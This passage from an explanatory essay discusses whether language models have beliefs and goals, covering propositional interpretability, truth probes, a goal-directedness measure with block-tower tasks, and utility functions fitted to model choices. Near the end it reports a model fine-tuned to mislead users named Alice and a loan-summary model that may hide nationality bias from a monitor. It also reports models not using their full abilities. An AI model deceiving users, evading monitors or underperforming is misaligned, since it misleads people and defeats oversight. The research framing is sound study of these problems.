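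*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that this is only a new definition and doesn't tell anyone whether language models have beliefs. Chalmers agrees that it is a definition. That objection doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the paper-buying agent, but the phrase "can be interpreted" is a bigger problem for her. McGregor and colleagues proved that every deterministic system can be interpreted as pursuing some goal, so she learns almost nothing from being told that an agent has quasi-desires. She needs to know which interpretation predicts well. If she requires an interpretation to do that, her position is close to Goldstein and Lederman's, whatever she calls the states she attributes to the agent.

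Chalmers has also proposed a research programme, propositional interpretability, that would look for beliefs and desires inside AI systems. Much existing work looks for concepts such as "bridge", but according to The Decoder, Chalmers wants to find attitudes to whole propositions, such as believing that the bridge is red or wanting to win. Finding these attitudes could supply evidence about an agent's drives that its behaviour does not provide. A reliable record of the paper-buying agent's beliefs would show whether it knew that there was no cheaper offer.

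The main difficulty is deciding which internal states count as beliefs. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists four conditions. Beliefs should be true where one would expect the system to get things right, fit together consistently, occur across different subjects, and help produce the system's output. The last condition concerns behaviour, so looking inside the system can't replace behavioural evidence. In 2024, Levinstein and Herrmann tested others' probes for detecting whether a model regards a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements used in training. They had probably learned to recognise something else, such as the style of a plain factual sentence.

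Desires would be even harder to detect, because researchers have no list of a model's known desires to train a probe on. They would also have to work out whose desire they had found. Keeling and Street cite research that found representations of emotions inside a language model. These representations tracked whichever emotion was relevant at that point in the dialogue, and did not by themselves track any one participant's feelings. A representation of wanting a discount could similarly stand for what Max wants or for what the supplier thinks he wants.

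### Whether a model uses the abilities it has

A model that does badly at a task may lack the ability or may not be trying very hard. Everitt and colleagues designed a measure to separate the two:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result on a task, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

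In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 cm tall. The best tower is 18 cm, and choosing two blocks at random gives 16 cm on average. A model that measures well enough to average 17.6 cm but actually averages 16.8 cm scores 0.8 / 1.6 = 0.5. Comparing it with a perfect builder would give 0.8 / 2 = 0.4, which would also penalize the model for its limited measuring skill.

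To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately. The model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error of about a tenth of the block's height. A single reading of an 8 cm block is typically off by about 0.8 cm, and the average of 16 readings by 0.2 cm. The researchers recorded how accurately a model estimated a block's height when that was its only task. They then simulated an agent with the same measurement accuracy building 10,000 towers, always from the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. Other tasks required the model to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while random actions and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted it.

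The evaluation covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Most models did not make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information, and they often took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use. Scores were fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts urging the models to try harder helped only somewhat. All eight models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current agents.

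Everitt and colleagues describe the missing measurements as unwillingness. But a model might stop early because it wrongly believes that two readings are enough, rather than because its desire is weak. It might also lack the separate ability to keep track of one job while doing another. The formula treats both as a lack of goal-directedness, because R* assumes that a model can combine whatever it can do separately.

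Persistence is also ambiguous. The researchers used the number of measurements as an alternative sign of goal-directedness, but warned that language models can get stuck repeating the same output. A model that measures a block forty times may be trying to get the height right or may be stuck in a loop.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Everitt and colleagues told the models what to achieve. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) instead tried to find out what models prefer when nobody gives them a goal. They asked models to choose between pairs of described outcomes and fitted a utility function to the choices. Because a model may choose differently when asked again, they treated the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing outcome A over outcome B is then

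P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the two means into a probability.

The utility model can fail to fit a language model's choices, so a good fit is informative. Suppose all the variances are ½ and A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0. The formula gives a probability of 0.84 for choosing A over B, the same for B over C, and about 0.98 for A over C. If the language model usually chose C over A instead, its preferences would be circular, and no set of means could fit them. Mazeika and colleagues found that a utility function fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

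This answers part of the objection that any behaviour fits some goal, since the researchers assign utilities to outcomes rather than to the model's own words. It does not show that the utilities would stay the same if the prompts were reworded. Freire and colleagues report that the values language models express can depend heavily on how a prompt is phrased, and that one model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. A utility function fitted to one set of prompts may therefore describe only the character those prompts bring out.

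The choices are also only statements, and a model may not act on them. A person may say in a survey that she prefers organic food and never buy any. To test whether a model's stated preferences guide its actions, researchers could give it tools and a task in which it has to give something up to get its stated preference.

### What someone writing a prompt needs to know

*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* (2024) argues that knowing about a model's graphics cards or network layers hardly helps a user get a useful answer from it. Like the walker, the model has no written design to consult. Users do better to treat it as a conversational partner that knows some things and is trying to help.

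Smith and colleagues give an everyday example of how attributing beliefs to a language model can be useful. A programmer notices that Gemini thinks his project uses one piece of software when it uses another, so he adds the correct information to the prompt and tries again. He found the problem and the remedy by attributing a false belief to Gemini, and information about the hardware would not have helped him.

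The essay's further claim, that people can't in practice distinguish a model's output from a person's, is less convincing. One reader replied that language models still have shocking gaps in their understanding, where predictions from the intentional stance fail. Another pointed out that people who say a thermostat "wants" something don't expect it to make long-term plans. They have different expectations for thermostats and for people, and would have to learn a third set for language models.

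Many of those details come from knowing how developers trained the model. Smith and colleagues discuss a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. An observer who thinks the model wants to mislead Alice will expect it to change tactics if she shows that she already knows the answer. Someone who knows about the fine-tuning will expect another wrong answer, because the training rewarded giving wrong answers to users with that name, not changing what they believe. Smith and colleagues think the fine-tuning is the more likely explanation.

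A model for assessing loans is a less certain case. It wrote summaries of applications, and a second copy of the model used them to decide who got a loan. Training rewarded the pair for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have been hiding its reasons from the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of describing these applicants harshly. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a habit, because the training was so narrow. A researcher could test this by telling the model that the monitor was off. If the model had been hiding its reasons, it could then mention nationality openly, whereas if it had only acquired a habit, it would go on writing harsh summaries.

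Knowing how a model was trained can also improve an intentional prediction instead of replacing it. An observer who suspected that gpt-oss-20b had learned from games to value keys could have predicted that it would detour toward useless keys. Dennett's rule for attributing beliefs requires knowing what the system has experienced, which for a language model is largely its training data and its prompt. If the paper supplier went out of business after the model's training data ended, and nobody has mentioned this in the instructions or emails, the observer should expect Max to keep writing to the supplier.
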